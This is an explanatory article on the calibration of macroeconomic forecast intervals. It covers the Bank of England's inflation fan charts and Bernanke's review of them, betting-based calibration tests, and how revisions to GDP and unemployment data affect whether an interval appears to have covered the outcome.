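In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), describes how staff and the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, built the charts each quarter.

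The centre of the fan was the mode, the single most likely value. It depended on assumptions, including that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets and that energy prices would follow futures prices. Staff updated the previous quarter's forecast with new data, and the committee's judgements usually carried over from round to round. The Bank's main model, COMPASS, assumes that people expect 2 percent inflation in the long run, so its forecasts tended to return to the 2 percent target. Bernanke lists the speed of this return among the model's known faults.

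The Bank based the fan's width on its forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on those of 2020. The whole fan was meant to contain the outcome 90 percent of the time, and a narrow band near the centre 30 percent of the time. Committee members could widen or narrow the fan if they thought uncertainty was unusual, but rarely did.

They more often changed the skew. The Bank's density joins halves of two normal distributions at the mode, with standard deviation σ₁ below it and σ₂ above it. The mean is then higher than the mode by √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁), or about 0.8 × (σ₂ − σ₁). With σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2, two thirds of the probability lies above the mode, and the 90 percent interval runs from 1.4 points below the mode to 3.6 points above it. Bernanke notes that the inflation fans were skewed considerably upward in recent years.

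### Mixed verdicts before the pandemic

Early evaluations of the inflation fans disagreed. Grob and colleagues cite two papers from 2004, by Michael Clements and Kenneth Wallis, that found systematic miscalibration. They also cite a more favourable assessment by Elder and colleagues in the Bank's own *Quarterly Bulletin* in 2005. Wallis thought the fans overstated uncertainty, the opposite of the later problem. The committee had published fans only since 1997, so these papers had only about two dozen year-ahead outcomes, from overlapping forecasts.

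Aikman and colleagues later judged the inflation fan charts fairly favourably, but they also found that quantile regressions did better in some respects, especially in the tails. A quantile regression estimates a chosen quantile of future inflation directly from current conditions, such as oil prices, expected inflation and slack in the economy. The upper end of an interval can therefore rise as these conditions change, even if the lower end does not.

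### Where inflation fell in the charts

The table compares fourth-quarter inflation in each year with the central forecasts the Bank made in November one and two years earlier, rounded to the nearest half percentage point.

| Quarter | Inflation, percent | Forecast one year earlier | Forecast two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 Q4 | 4.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 Q4 | 10.8 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2023 Q4 | 4.2 | 5 | 2 |

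The monthly rate peaked at 11.1 percent in late 2022. That was more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021, according to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026).

The Bank's fan chart from late 2021 would have had to extend more than 7 points above its centre to contain inflation in the last quarter of 2022. A symmetric 90 percent interval that wide needs a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the root mean squared error of the Bank's year-ahead forecasts was only 0.64 points in 2015–19. Doubling that error and using it as the standard deviation would have given an interval of about ±2.1 points. With that interval, both forecasts for 2021 and both for 2022 would still have missed. For late 2023, the forecast made one year earlier would have covered the outcome, and the forecast made two years earlier would have narrowly missed it.

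Skewing the intervals could have helped with the first misses but not the largest. The skewed interval in the example above extends 3.6 points above its centre, which is enough to cover the 2.9-point error in 2021 but only half of what was needed in 2022.

Other central banks did about as badly. The next table gives the root mean squared errors that Bernanke calculated for year-ahead inflation forecasts. The last column gives the highest coverage that a 90 percent interval based on the 2015–19 errors could have had in the later period, if errors were normally distributed with a mean of zero. Any bias would lower the coverage.

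| Central bank | Error in 2015–19, points | Error from 2021 Q2 to 2023 Q3, points | Highest possible coverage, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 | 18 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 | 17 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 | 10 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 | 17 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 | 36 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 | 20 |

These are not the coverage rates of published intervals. The Bank of England's error record, for example, went back to 2004 and so included the financial crisis, which would have made its fan chart wider than one based only on errors from 2015–19.

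### Shocks and slow reactions

Much of the peak error came from events that forecasters could not have known about. UK gas prices rose by 520 percent between the beginning of 2021 and August 2022. When Bank of England staff put actual energy prices into the models behind the August 2021 forecast, the peak error fell by about half. Other global factors, such as the prices of traded goods, explained most of the rest.

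This is a better excuse for the central forecast than for the width of the fan. An interval should allow for the chance that energy prices differ from futures prices. The Bank's interval allowed for this only to the extent that energy surprises had caused forecast errors since 2004, and none of those surprises was as large as this one.

The shocks do not fully explain why the misses continued. The Bank's evaluation found that its medium-term inflation forecasts were repeatedly too low after 2022, probably in part because high inflation pushed up wages, which then pushed up prices. A model that pulls inflation back towards 2 percent will keep forecasting too low if that pull has weakened. Hendry's differenced models are meant to correct this fault.

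Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) argue in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* that the Bank reacted too slowly. They show that a run of one-step-ahead errors that have the same sign and keep growing, as the Bank's did, contains enough information to estimate the new trend. Bernanke's figures suggest that there was a signal to detect, since the root mean squared error one quarter ahead rose from 0.20 points in 2015–19 to 1.23 between the second quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2023. But a forecaster who extrapolated the rise in inflation would also have had to recognise when it ended, as inflation fell by more than 6 points during 2023.

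*Forecasting for monetary policy* found that the Bank's central inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks. In the Bank's own report, year-ahead errors over 2015–25 were about 20 percent higher for a simple autoregression than for the Bank, and about 10 percent higher for a Bayesian VAR. The Bank did no better than either model two and three years ahead. These comparisons don't measure coverage, since the most accurate forecaster can still publish intervals that are far too narrow.

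### Bernanke's case against the fan charts

Bernanke recommended that the Bank stop publishing fan charts. He called past forecast errors a defensible starting point for the width of the fans, but noted that they do not reflect changes in the economy, the shocks or the forecasting process. He thought the committee's adjustments to width and skew had little or no basis in data and so gave a false sense of precision. The fans for inflation, growth and unemployment were also set separately, although more risk in one should change the others. Making them consistent would take hundreds of simulations. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed saw little value in the charts.

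He based his case on how the Bank built and used the fan charts rather than on how often outcomes fell outside them. He proposed replacing them with a regular section on uncertainty in the Bank's quarterly report, which would record past errors, analyse recent ones, discuss risks and possibly include alternative scenarios. The record of past errors would still be slow to reflect a new crisis, but readers would see the errors themselves instead of probabilities derived from them.

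The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. By 2026 the published forecast was a baseline that a majority of the committee considered reasonable, rather than the committee's best collective judgement. In April 2026, with a conflict in the Middle East pushing up energy prices, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios and, for the first time since May 2020, no central forecast.

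In his speech *Central reservations*, committee member Alan Taylor (2026) defends the fan chart, which the Bank no longer draws. He argues that its reputation suffered mainly because the central forecast and the skew were sometimes wrong, and because the chart mixed statistics with ad hoc judgement. He warns that removing it may make the forecast seem more precise than it is, since the uncertainty remains.

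Scenarios also make forecasts harder to check. The Bank attached no probability to the range spanned by its three scenarios, so an outcome outside that range does not count as a miss. In the most severe scenario, staff set energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile implied by options markets, but the resulting inflation path need not be at the 95th percentile of inflation.

### Betting against a forecast

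To test calibration, Grob and colleagues use the e-values introduced earlier, which work like payoffs on bets against the forecast. Before each inflation figure is released, the bettor fits a beta distribution to the PIT values of earlier forecasts. Its density curve over the interval from 0 to 1 can be flat, tilted, humped or U-shaped. A one-unit bet pays the height of this curve at the next PIT value. If the forecasts are calibrated, their PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average payoff equals the area under the curve, which is always 1.

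Suppose past outcomes often fell in the tails, so the bettor has settled on the U-shaped curve 1/(π√(z(1 − z))), where z is the PIT value. An outcome in the middle, at z = 0.5, multiplies the bettor's money by 0.64. An outcome at z = 0.99 multiplies it by 3.2, so four of these in a row turn one unit into about 105. Grob and colleagues treat 100 units as clear evidence against calibration.

The bettor can check the total after every outcome and stop when it reaches 100. If the forecasts were calibrated and the total reached 100 more than 1 percent of the time, a bettor who always stopped there would end with more than one unit on average. That is impossible in a fair game, so the false alarm rate is at most 1 percent however often the bettor checks.

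Forecasts 12 months ahead overlap, so Grob and colleagues run 12 separate series of bets, each on outcomes a year apart, and average them. To keep the same false alarm rate, they multiply the threshold by e × ln 12, which raises it to about 675.

### Three economies, nine models

Grob and colleagues forecast annual consumer price inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The tests cover 470 one-month forecasts for the United States from 1986, 305 for Switzerland from 2000 and 175 for the euro area from 2010, all ending in April 2025. The researchers re-estimated the models every month on all data up to that point, but used 2025 vintages of the data.

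The nine models include an autoregression for monthly changes in inflation, three Bayesian VARs with different priors, a factor model that summarises about 20 series, and a machine-learning method called a random forest. The simplest model uses the latest inflation rate as its central forecast and bases the width of its interval on all past forecast errors at the same horizon. Grob and colleagues note that this resembles how the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank set their intervals.

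The table gives the highest total the bets reached for three of the models. The Bayesian VAR uses the Minnesota prior.

| Economy and horizon | Threshold | No change | Autoregression | Bayesian VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1 month | 100 | 1,870 | 18,200 | 2 × 10²² |
| United States, 12 months | 675 | 40 | 6 | 7 × 10³¹ |
| Euro area, 1 month | 100 | 1,210 | 200 | 1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Euro area, 12 months | 675 | 12 | 205,000 | 3 × 10⁵² |
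| Switzerland, 1 month | 100 | 2 | 1 | 203 |
| Switzerland, 12 months | 675 | 2 | 2 | 3,640 |

The Bayesian VARs, whose densities were too narrow, failed in Switzerland as well as in the United States and the euro area. One version's three-month forecasts for the euro area crossed the threshold by mid-2021, more than a year before inflation peaked. The factor model's one-month forecasts for the euro area looked calibrated until late 2022, when the total began to rise towards 19 million.

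The simple models were often well calibrated. In Switzerland, there was no evidence against their calibration at any horizon. In the United States, most of the evidence against their one-month forecasts built up in the 1990s. Evidence against the factor model built up in a similar way, and its densities in those years were too wide. The euro area was the only place where the simple models' one-month forecasts failed during the inflation surge.

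The 12-month results for the euro area warrant more caution because splitting at most 175 forecasts into 12 series leaves about 14 outcomes in each. The test therefore had little power, which may be why the no-change forecast passed. Becker and colleagues found low coverage for the G7 in 2020–23 using similar intervals.

The Bayesian VARs' intervals are probably too narrow at longer horizons partly because of how Grob and colleagues calculated their width. The VARs forecast monthly changes in inflation, and Grob and colleagues summed the monthly variances to get the 12-month variance, which assumes that the errors are independent. If 30 percent of each month's change carries over into the next, a 90 percent interval calculated this way covers only 79 percent of outcomes. The no-change forecast avoids the problem because its intervals are based on actual 12-month errors. Summing the variances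 cannot explain the failures one month ahead.

A complicated model could forecast better than a simple one. For US inflation 12 months ahead, the random forest had a root mean squared error of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the no-change forecast, and there was no strong evidence that it was miscalibrated.

### What the bets can miss

One of the nine models allows a direct check of coverage. It treats the latest 20 monthly inflation rates as equally likely outcomes. If the next rate were exchangeable with these 20, it would fall between the lowest and the highest with probability 19/21, or about 90 percent. The table shows how often the next rate fell within that range.

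| Months ahead | United States, percent | Euro area, percent | Switzerland, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 54 | 66 |
| 3 | 66 | 44 | 61 |
| 6 | 58 | 40 | 53 |
| 12 | 49 | 39 | 49 |

Inflation drifts too much for the past 20 months to be a fair sample of the coming months. These figures cover the whole evaluation period, so the problem was not confined to the surge. Although 46 percent of outcomes for the one-month euro area forecasts fell at or beyond the edge of the range, bets against those forecasts never made a profit, so a low betting total is weak evidence that a forecast is calibrated.

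The bets also lose money when a fault in the forecasts reverses. In the early 2000s the US factor model's densities went from too wide to too narrow, and the total fell because the bettor was still betting that they were too wide.

Even so, the bets detected failures that a standard test missed. Grob and colleagues also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares all the PIT values at once with a uniform distribution. It did not reject calibration for any Bayesian VAR one month ahead in the United States or the euro area, although the bets had given overwhelming evidence against it there. Because the test pools the whole record, it can miss a few years of very poor forecasts.

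### Did forecasters widen their densities?

Professional forecasters can raise their stated uncertainty without waiting for a model's estimate to rise. Every quarter, the European Central Bank asks a panel of them to assign probabilities to ranges of future inflation. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, compared the variance of these probability distributions with expected inflation a year ahead in 109 surveys from 1999 to 2026.

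When forecasters expected inflation below the 2 percent target, the average variance did not depend on how far below. Above the target, it rose by 0.86 squared percentage points for each point of expected overshoot. At 4 percent expected inflation, this adds 1.7 squared points. If the density is normal, that addition alone corresponds to a 90 percent interval of about ±2.2 points, and the uncertainty forecasters already had at 2 percent widens the interval further.

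Forecasters widened their densities during the surge, but only once they expected high inflation. Vansteenberghe found that their uncertainty tracked the overshoot they expected rather than past swings in energy prices. A forecaster who still expected 2 percent inflation a year ahead would typically have had a density no wider than in calm times. Recalibrated intervals, which researchers have tested on EU inflation, instead widen after outcomes fall outside them.

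Vansteenberghe's explanation is that nobody can tell whether a central bank is tolerating a temporary overshoot or its effective target has drifted. Larger shocks at high inflation could produce much the same pattern, and the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The study measures the width of the forecast densities but not their coverage, so it does not show whether they became wide enough. Forecasters have stayed more cautious since the surge. In 2024–26, the standard deviations of their forecast densities were about 12 percent larger than predicted from the distance between expected inflation and the target.

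US survey densities are harder to use for this period because the highest answer category was "4% or more". In the third and fourth quarters of 2022, forecasters put more than four fifths of their probability for current-year inflation in that category. Their answers therefore give no usable upper end for a 90 percent interval, and Vansteenberghe dropped both surveys from the US analysis.

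## Outcomes that were themselves mismeasured: GDP and unemployment in 2020–21

The official figures for GDP and unemployment in the pandemic are less certain than those for UK inflation. The UK statistics office has revised its estimate of growth in 2020 by more than a percentage point, and the official US unemployment rate for April 2020 still contains a known error. The choice of figure can therefore determine whether a prediction interval contained the outcome.

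### UK growth in 2020 and 2021

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) first estimated that UK GDP fell by 9.9 percent in 2020. City AM's *Budget* (2021) lists this figure beside the 11.3 percent fall that the Office for Budget Responsibility had forecast in November 2020. By that measure, the forecast was 1.4 percentage points too pessimistic. But the ONS revised the fall to 11.0 percent in its 2022 annual accounts, the Blue Book, which reduced the forecast error to 0.3 percentage points.

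A year later, ONS (2023) reduced the estimated fall in GDP in 2020 to 10.4 percent and raised growth in 2021 from 7.6 to 8.7 percent. These revisions moved GDP in the last quarter of 2021 from 1.2 percent below its level in the last quarter of 2019 to 0.6 percent above it. The next Blue Book made the 2020 fall slightly smaller and 2021 growth a little lower, according to City AM's *UK economy’s recovery from pandemic stronger than first thought*. ONS (2025) then again added new and revised survey data for 2021.

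Early GDP estimates are rough because the ONS does not yet have full data on the goods and services that businesses use up in production. GDP counts value added, which is output minus these inputs. The ONS measures them fully only 18 to 24 months after the year in question, when it reconciles output, income and spending across 112 industries and products. Until then, it assumes that inputs make up the same share of each industry's output as in the last reconciled year. For 2021, that year was 2020, when lockdowns disrupted most businesses.

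Suppose an industry produces output worth 100 and uses inputs worth 50. If output grows by 10 percent and the input share stays the same, value added also grows by 10 percent. If the input share instead falls from 50 to 45 percent, value added grows by 21 percent.

Wholesale and retail trade made the largest contribution to the revision of services growth in 2021, accounting for 1.9 points of the 3.9-point increase. The early estimate of retail growth, based on turnover adjusted for prices, was 1.5 percent. The reconciled estimate, based on a more detailed measure of retailers' margins, was 10.8 percent.

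For 2020, the difficulty was separating changes in prices from changes in volumes. The ONS left the fall in GDP at current prices unchanged at 5.8 percent but lowered its estimate of the rise in prices across the economy from 5.9 to 5.1 percent, which made the estimated fall in volume smaller.

Health and education made this separation especially hard. Public hospitals and schools mostly don't charge market prices, so the ONS measures their output largely by counting activities such as treatments and pupils taught. When hospitals postponed operations and schools closed, measured output fell even though spending did not. Because countries measure public services differently, their GDP figures for 2020 are hard to compare. The OBR, the UK's fiscal watchdog, compared countries' GDP shortfalls with and without government consumption.

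The 2023 revision changed quarterly GDP growth in 2020 and 2021 by 0.26 percentage points on average, ignoring sign. Over the whole period from 1997 to mid-2023, the average was 0.09 points, according to ONS. These changes are small compared with the collapse in GDP. The revision moved growth in the second quarter of 2020 from −21.0 to −20.3 percent, and an interval published before the pandemic missed both figures by a wide margin. Revisions therefore matter mainly for forecasts made after the crisis had begun.

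### One forecast, different verdicts

In October 2020, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research's *Prospects for the UK Economy* (Küçük, Lenoël and Macqueen, 2020) forecast UK GDP growth of −10.5 percent for 2020 and 5.9 percent for 2021. Its 80 percent fan around the path of GDP allowed for a 20 percent chance of another lockdown as severe as the first.

We can see how revisions affect a narrower interval by placing Krüger and Plett's 80 percent intervals for German forecasts around these two central forecasts. Those intervals are ±0.3 points for the current year and ±2.0 points for the next.

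| Official estimate | Growth in 2020, percent | Inside −10.8 to −10.2? | Growth in 2021, percent | Inside 3.9 to 7.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | −9.9 | No | Not yet available | – |
| Before the 2023 revision | −11.0 | No | 7.6 | Yes |
| September 2023 | −10.4 | Yes | 8.7 | No |

The 2023 revision moves the 2020 outcome inside its prediction interval and the 2021 outcome outside its interval. A wider interval would have been less sensitive to revision, since ±0.6 points is enough to contain all three figures for 2020.

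The Bank of England's November 2020 forecast shows the same problem for the level of GDP. The Bank expected GDP to fall by 11 percent over the four quarters of 2020 and grow by 11 percent over those of 2021, which would leave it 1.2 percent below its starting point. The ONS reported exactly that shortfall before the 2023 revision. Against the revised data, the forecast was 1.8 points too low.

According to the notes to the Bank's fan chart, the 90 percent band refers to the "mature estimate of GDP", so a first release is the wrong figure to check it against. The Bank had earlier defined a mature estimate as the figure once the revisions process is complete, but it gave no date, and the ONS was still changing its 2021 data in 2025. Becker and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by fixing the vintage in advance. Their figures for 2020 date from autumn 2021, before both the 2022 and the 2023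 revisions.

### The Bank of England's fan around past GDP

From November 2007 the Bank of England also drew its GDP fan around past quarters, to show how far the ONS might still revise its estimates. The fan is narrower for older quarters because fewer revisions remain. Its centre can differ from the official figure when the Monetary Policy Committee expects a revision in one direction. The committee draws on staff models of past revisions and its own judgement to set the fan.

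Galvão and Mitchell (2023), in *Real-Time Perceptions of Historical GDP Data Uncertainty*, used these fans to measure how uncertain the committee thought the data were. In February 2018, for example, the ONS put growth over the four quarters of 2017 at 1.5 percent, and the committee's standard deviation for that figure was 1.1 percentage points. If the committee expected no revision on average, its 95 percent interval ran from −0.7 to 3.7 percent, so it was not sure whether the economy had grown. The fan was almost as wide one quarter into the past as one quarter into the future.

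The committee had reason to be cautious. At the time, the ONS published its first estimate of GDP about 27 days after the quarter ended, with only 44 percent of the data it would eventually have. For quarters from mid-2007 to early 2015, the root mean squared difference between the first estimate of four-quarter growth and the figure published three years later was 1.3 percentage points.

Galvão and Mitchell also checked how often the three-year figure fell within the Bank's 68 percent intervals. They compared those intervals with ones based only on the mean and standard deviation of past revisions known at the time.

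| Quarters after the period | Coverage of the Bank's 68 percent intervals, percent | Coverage of intervals from past revisions, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 61 |
| 6 | 74 | 55 |
| 12 | 97 | 87 |

If outcomes were independent, the standard error for 31 quarters would be about 8 percentage points, so only the results after 12 quarters are clearly different from 68 percent. If the Bank's intervals had been calibrated for these older data, at least 30 of the 31 outcomes would have fallen inside them only about once in 10,000 times.

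Galvão and Mitchell give two possible explanations for these wide intervals. The committee may have overestimated future revisions, or it may have included errors that revisions do not remove, such as sampling errors from surveying only some businesses. Statistical offices do not publish sampling errors for GDP, so researchers cannot use the data to distinguish the two explanations.

Galvão and Mitchell found that the Bank's densities for 12-quarter-old data were better calibrated when they used the figure published after four years, rather than three, as the outcome. Data that old have only one more quarter in which to change before the three-year estimate, but five before the four-year estimate. *The GDP fan charts*, an earlier evaluation of the Bank's forecasts, also found that conclusions about longer horizons depended somewhat on which GDP estimate was used.

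Revisions, like forecast errors, tend to be larger in recessions. *Measuring Data Uncertainty* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, found that uncertainty about UK GDP data rose sharply at the start of the 2008–09 recession. In the 2023 version, the Bank's densities and those based on past revisions alone both became much less accurate in that recession, though the Bank's did better. The committee's judgement may have helped, because an average of revisions since 1983 changes slowly in a crisis.

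The test ends with growth in early 2015, so it does not show how well the method would have worked in the pandemic. The revision of the 2020 estimate from −9.9 to −11.0 percent was as large as the standard deviation the committee had used for a first estimate in 2018. But that standard deviation applied to four-quarter growth, and revisions to annual averages are usually smaller.

Diebold (2020), commenting on this work, asked how tests based on the PIT should change when the outcome is only an estimate. If the official figure contains noise, a density forecast that describes true GDP correctly will look too narrow.

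### US unemployment in April 2020

The US error arose in the monthly household interviews that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the unemployment rate. People with a job who did no work in the survey week count as employed if they were on holiday or ill, and as unemployed if they were on temporary layoff and expected to be called back.

In spring 2020, many people told survey interviewers that they had a job but their workplace was closed. Interviewers had instructions to record them as on layoff. BLS's *Update on the misclassification that affected the unemployment rate* (2020) explains that interviewers instead recorded many as absent for "other reasons", so the data counted them as employed.

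BLS estimated the effect of misclassification on the unemployment rate from the number of people recorded as absent from work for "other reasons". Its *Frequently asked questions* (2020) reports 8.1 million such people in April 2020, compared with an April average of 620,000 in 2016–2019. Counting the extra 7.5 million as unemployed instead of employed raises the unemployment rate by 4.8 points, with the labour force unchanged at 155.8 million. BLS repeated the calculation in later months.

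| Month in 2020 | Reported unemployment, percent | With all extra absences counted as unemployed, percent |
|---|---|---|
| April | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| May | 13.3 | 16.4 |
| June | 11.1 | 12.3 |

BLS calls the higher figures an upper bound. Some of the extra people were probably business owners, who count as employed even when their business is closed. Others may not have expected to be called back, or may not have been available for work. Upjohn Institute's *Will the True Unemployment Rate Please Stand Up?* (2020) treats the same numbers as best estimates. On that basis, the survey missed 30 percent of workers on temporary layoff in April and 25 percent in May.

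An interval of 15 to 20 percent for April would have missed the official rate but contained the upper bound. A forecaster could therefore have been right about how many people would be laid off and still have missed the published outcome. A pre-pandemic interval centred near 3.5 percent would have missed both figures.

BLS also published a 90 percent interval for the monthly change in the unemployment rate. The official increase in April was 10.3 percentage points, with an interval from 10.0 to 10.6. If the extra absences in both March and April are counted as unemployment, the increase was about 14 points. The interval accounted only for sampling error, the chance that the surveyed households differed from the whole population. It did not account for wrongly recorded answers or any bias from the fall in the response rate from 83 to 70 percent.

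### Why the error was never revised away

The ONS could improve its GDP figures for 2020 and 2021 because tax records and annual business surveys later provided new information. BLS's *Impact of the coronavirus (COVID-19) pandemic on The Employment Situation* (2020) explains that people recorded as absent for "other reasons" were never asked whether they expected to be called back or could return to work. Unlike the ONS, BLS had no second source for the missing information, so it could not tell which of these people were unemployed.

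Later interviews could not easily show who had been misclassified in April 2020. Brookings' *Who are the potentially misclassified in the employment report?* (2020) found that many of those possibly misclassified had a different status in May. Their situation may have changed, or interviewers may have recorded the same situation differently.

BLS also left the official rate unchanged because, on principle, it accepts the household survey's answers as recorded. It knew of no ad hoc change to the answers about employment in the survey's 80-year history. Changing them would have required guesses and could have looked like manipulation, so BLS published its estimate of the error separately.

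This makes unemployment a different problem from GDP, because waiting three years for a mature figure does not remove the error. An evaluator can only check the interval against both the official rate and the upper bound, and report whether the result changes.

### Seasonal adjustment in extreme months

The seasonal adjustment is one part of the unemployment figures that can still change. Before the pandemic, BLS assumed for most series that the seasonal effect was proportional to the level. Under that assumption, a sudden jump in unemployment produces an equally sudden jump in the adjustment.

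Suppose unemployment in a certain month is usually 5 percent above its underlying level. A proportional seasonal adjustment then removes about 0.3 million people from the count when 6 million are unemployed, and about 1.1 million when 23 million are. If the true seasonal effect is still 0.3 million in the second case, the adjusted unemployment rate is about half a percentage point too low.

For April 2020, BLS switched the series with significant outliers to a seasonal effect that does not grow with the level of the series. It also marked the extreme observations as outliers in its seasonal adjustment models. At the end of each year, BLS reviews the seasonal factors and can revise the past five years of adjusted figures. These revisions can change the published unemployment rate slightly, but they do not reclassify the workers whom interviewers recorded as employed.

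## Data revisions and interval width: 25 US series

The revisions in the previous section changed the outcome used to evaluate an interval, but revisions can also give the interval itself the wrong width. A forecaster who fits a model to the latest vintage uses mostly revised figures, while the forecast starts from a first release and often predicts the next first release. The model's past errors can then be smaller or larger than its errors in real time. Clements (2017), in *Assessing macro uncertainty in real-time when data are subject to revision*, calculated this effect and tested a correction on 25 US series.

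### News and noise

Statistical agencies revise most macroeconomic series many times. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) counts an average of 10.3 revisions per observation for US real GDP, 12.9 for payroll employment and 10.7 for inflation in the price index for consumer spending. The first GDP estimate comes out about a month after the quarter ends. According to Clements and Galvão's *Data revisions and real-time forecasting* (2019), a quarter of that estimate's components are extrapolated trends, compared with 13 percent in the third estimate. Three annual revisions follow, then occasional benchmark revisions.

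*News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) describes two extreme cases of data revision. If the first release is the best possible forecast of the revised figure, the revision is news. It cannot be predicted from the first release, and revised growth rates vary more than first releases because they contain more information. If the first release is the revised figure plus a measurement error, the revision is noise. Revised growth rates then vary less than first releases, and the revision is partly predictable because an unusually high first release probably contains a positive error.

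To tell news from noise, researchers regress the revision on the first release and then on the revised figure. A clear relationship with the first release rules out pure news, and one with the revised figure rules out pure noise. For US gross national product, a close relative of GDP, Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions between 1975 and 1982 behaved like news. The revisions were also large enough that, after a first estimate of zero growth, the final figure had an 18 percent chance of exceeding 2 percent at an annual rate.

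### Why the model's errors mislead

Suppose, as Clements does, that the revised figure y, measured from its mean, follows a first-order autoregression:

yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + ηₜ + vₜ

Here η is an ordinary shock with variance σ², and v is the part of the change that the agency learns about only after the first release. The first release x also contains a measurement error e:

xₜ = yₜ − vₜ + eₜ

The agency publishes yₜ itself one quarter later. With pure news, e is always zero and v has variance r², and with pure noise the roles of e and v are swapped.

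The forecaster has revised figures for every quarter except the latest. In a large sample that one figure has little effect on the estimates, so least squares recovers the true φ, and the estimated error variance is the variance of η + v. This variance is σ² + r² when revisions are news and σ² when they are noise.

The forecast for the next quarter is φxₜ, which with noise equals φ(yₜ + eₜ). The first release for that quarter will be φyₜ + ηₜ₊₁ + eₜ₊₁. The forecast error is therefore ηₜ₊₁ + eₜ₊₁ − φeₜ, with variance σ² + (1 + φ²)r². Measurement error enters through both the starting point and the outcome, but the model's residuals contain neither error.

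If revisions are news, the forecast is φ(yₜ − vₜ) and the next first release is φyₜ + ηₜ₊₁, so the error is ηₜ₊₁ + φvₜ, with variance σ² + φ²r². This is less than the model's estimated variance, because the model's residuals come from predicting revised figures, which include news missing from the first release.

If the target is the revised figure, the news vₜ₊₁ adds r² to the error variance, but the noise eₜ₊₁ does not affect it. The table gives all four cases with φ = 0.5, σ² = 1 and r² = 0.5. The last column is the coverage of a nominal 90 percent interval.

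| Revisions and target | Variance estimated by the model | True error variance | Coverage, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, first release | σ² = 1 | σ² + (1 + φ²)r² = 1.625 | 80 |
| Noise, revised figure | σ² = 1 | σ² + φ²r² = 1.125 | 88 |
| News, first release | σ² + r² = 1.5 | σ² + φ²r² = 1.125 | 94 |
| News, revised figure | σ² + r² = 1.5 | σ² + (1 + φ²)r² = 1.625 | 89 |

In the earlier coverage formula, d is 0 in every row and k is the square root of the ratio of true to estimated variance. When revisions are noise and the target is the first release, k is 1.27. With either type of revision, intervals for the revised figure are only slightly too narrow, because the model's residuals omit only the error in the starting point.

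### More data do not help

These coverage rates do not depend on the sample size, so a forecaster with 400 quarters of data would still estimate the wrong variance, only more precisely. The distortion arises even when the errors are normal and the model is exactly right, so it is separate from the faults forecasters usually look for in such intervals.

Clements confirmed this by simulation, using a published model of revisions to US output growth. When the revisions were noise and large relative to the ordinary shocks, nominal 90 percent intervals for the first release covered 79 percent of outcomes with 25 observations, 81 percent with 50 and 82 percent with 200. Without revisions, coverage at the same sample sizes was 86, 88 and 89 percent.

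In the large-revision version, the ordinary shocks had only a quarter of their estimated standard deviation. With 200 observations and shocks of the estimated size, coverage was 89 percent for noise revisions and 92 percent for news revisions. The distortion may therefore be only one or two percentage points for a series like output growth.

A coverage test can easily miss even the larger distortion. In simulated sequences of 100 forecasts, which would take 25 years to collect at one per quarter, the test failed to reject the too-narrow intervals about four times in ten.

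### Fitting the model to first releases

The solution is to fit the model to data that have been revised as little as the data it forecasts from. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger proposed this method, now called real-time-vintage estimation, for central forecasts in *The Use and Abuse of Real-Time Data in Economic Forecasting* (2003). For each past quarter, the outcome is the first release, and the predictors are the earlier quarters' figures as published one vintage earlier.

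US GDP data in the survey by Clements and Galvão show how conventional and real-time-vintage estimation differ. The early 2015 vintage put growth at 1.2 percent in the third quarter of 2014 and 0.7 percent in the fourth, but the first release for the third quarter had been 0.9 percent. A conventional regression on the 2015 vintage pairs the fourth-quarter outcome of 0.7 with 1.2 as the previous quarter's growth, while real-time-vintage estimation pairs it with 0.9, the figure available when a forecaster would have had to predict that outcome. For older quarters, the conventional regression uses revised figures for both the outcome and the previous quarter's growth.

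The survey quotes Kundan Kishor and Evan Koenig, who compare the conventional practice to building a cider press and then feeding it oranges. Forecasters estimate the model's coefficients from heavily revised figures, but then put fresh figures into the model to make the forecast.

When a model is estimated on real-time vintages, its past errors are of the same kind as its next forecast error, so the residual variance matches the forecast error variance. The half-width of the 90 percent interval for the first release rises from 1.64 to 2.07 in the example with noise and falls from 2.01 to 1.74 in the example with news. Coverage is 90 percent in both cases if the sample is large.

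Noise also lowers the coefficient, from 0.5 to 0.36, because part of any unusual first release is measurement error that doesn't help predict the next quarter. Using the lower coefficient reduces the central forecast's mean squared error by only 2 percent, from 1.625 to 1.591, and the noise still widens the interval by 26 percent.

### The test on 25 US series

Clements tested the repair on 25 quarterly US series, including GDP and its components, price indices, unemployment, wages and other kinds of income. The forecasts use data vintages from the second quarter of 1996 to the first quarter of 2011. Two vintages had too many missing values to use, leaving 58 forecasts per series. Each forecast is for one quarter ahead and comes from an autoregression with two lags, re-estimated every quarter on about 12 years of data. The first release counts as the outcome.

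The regression tests described above classified nine series as having news revisions and seven as having noise revisions. The other nine fitted neither description, mostly because the tests ruled out both pure types. As the theory predicts, the conventional method estimated a larger standard deviation than the repaired method did for all nine news series and a smaller one for all seven noise series.

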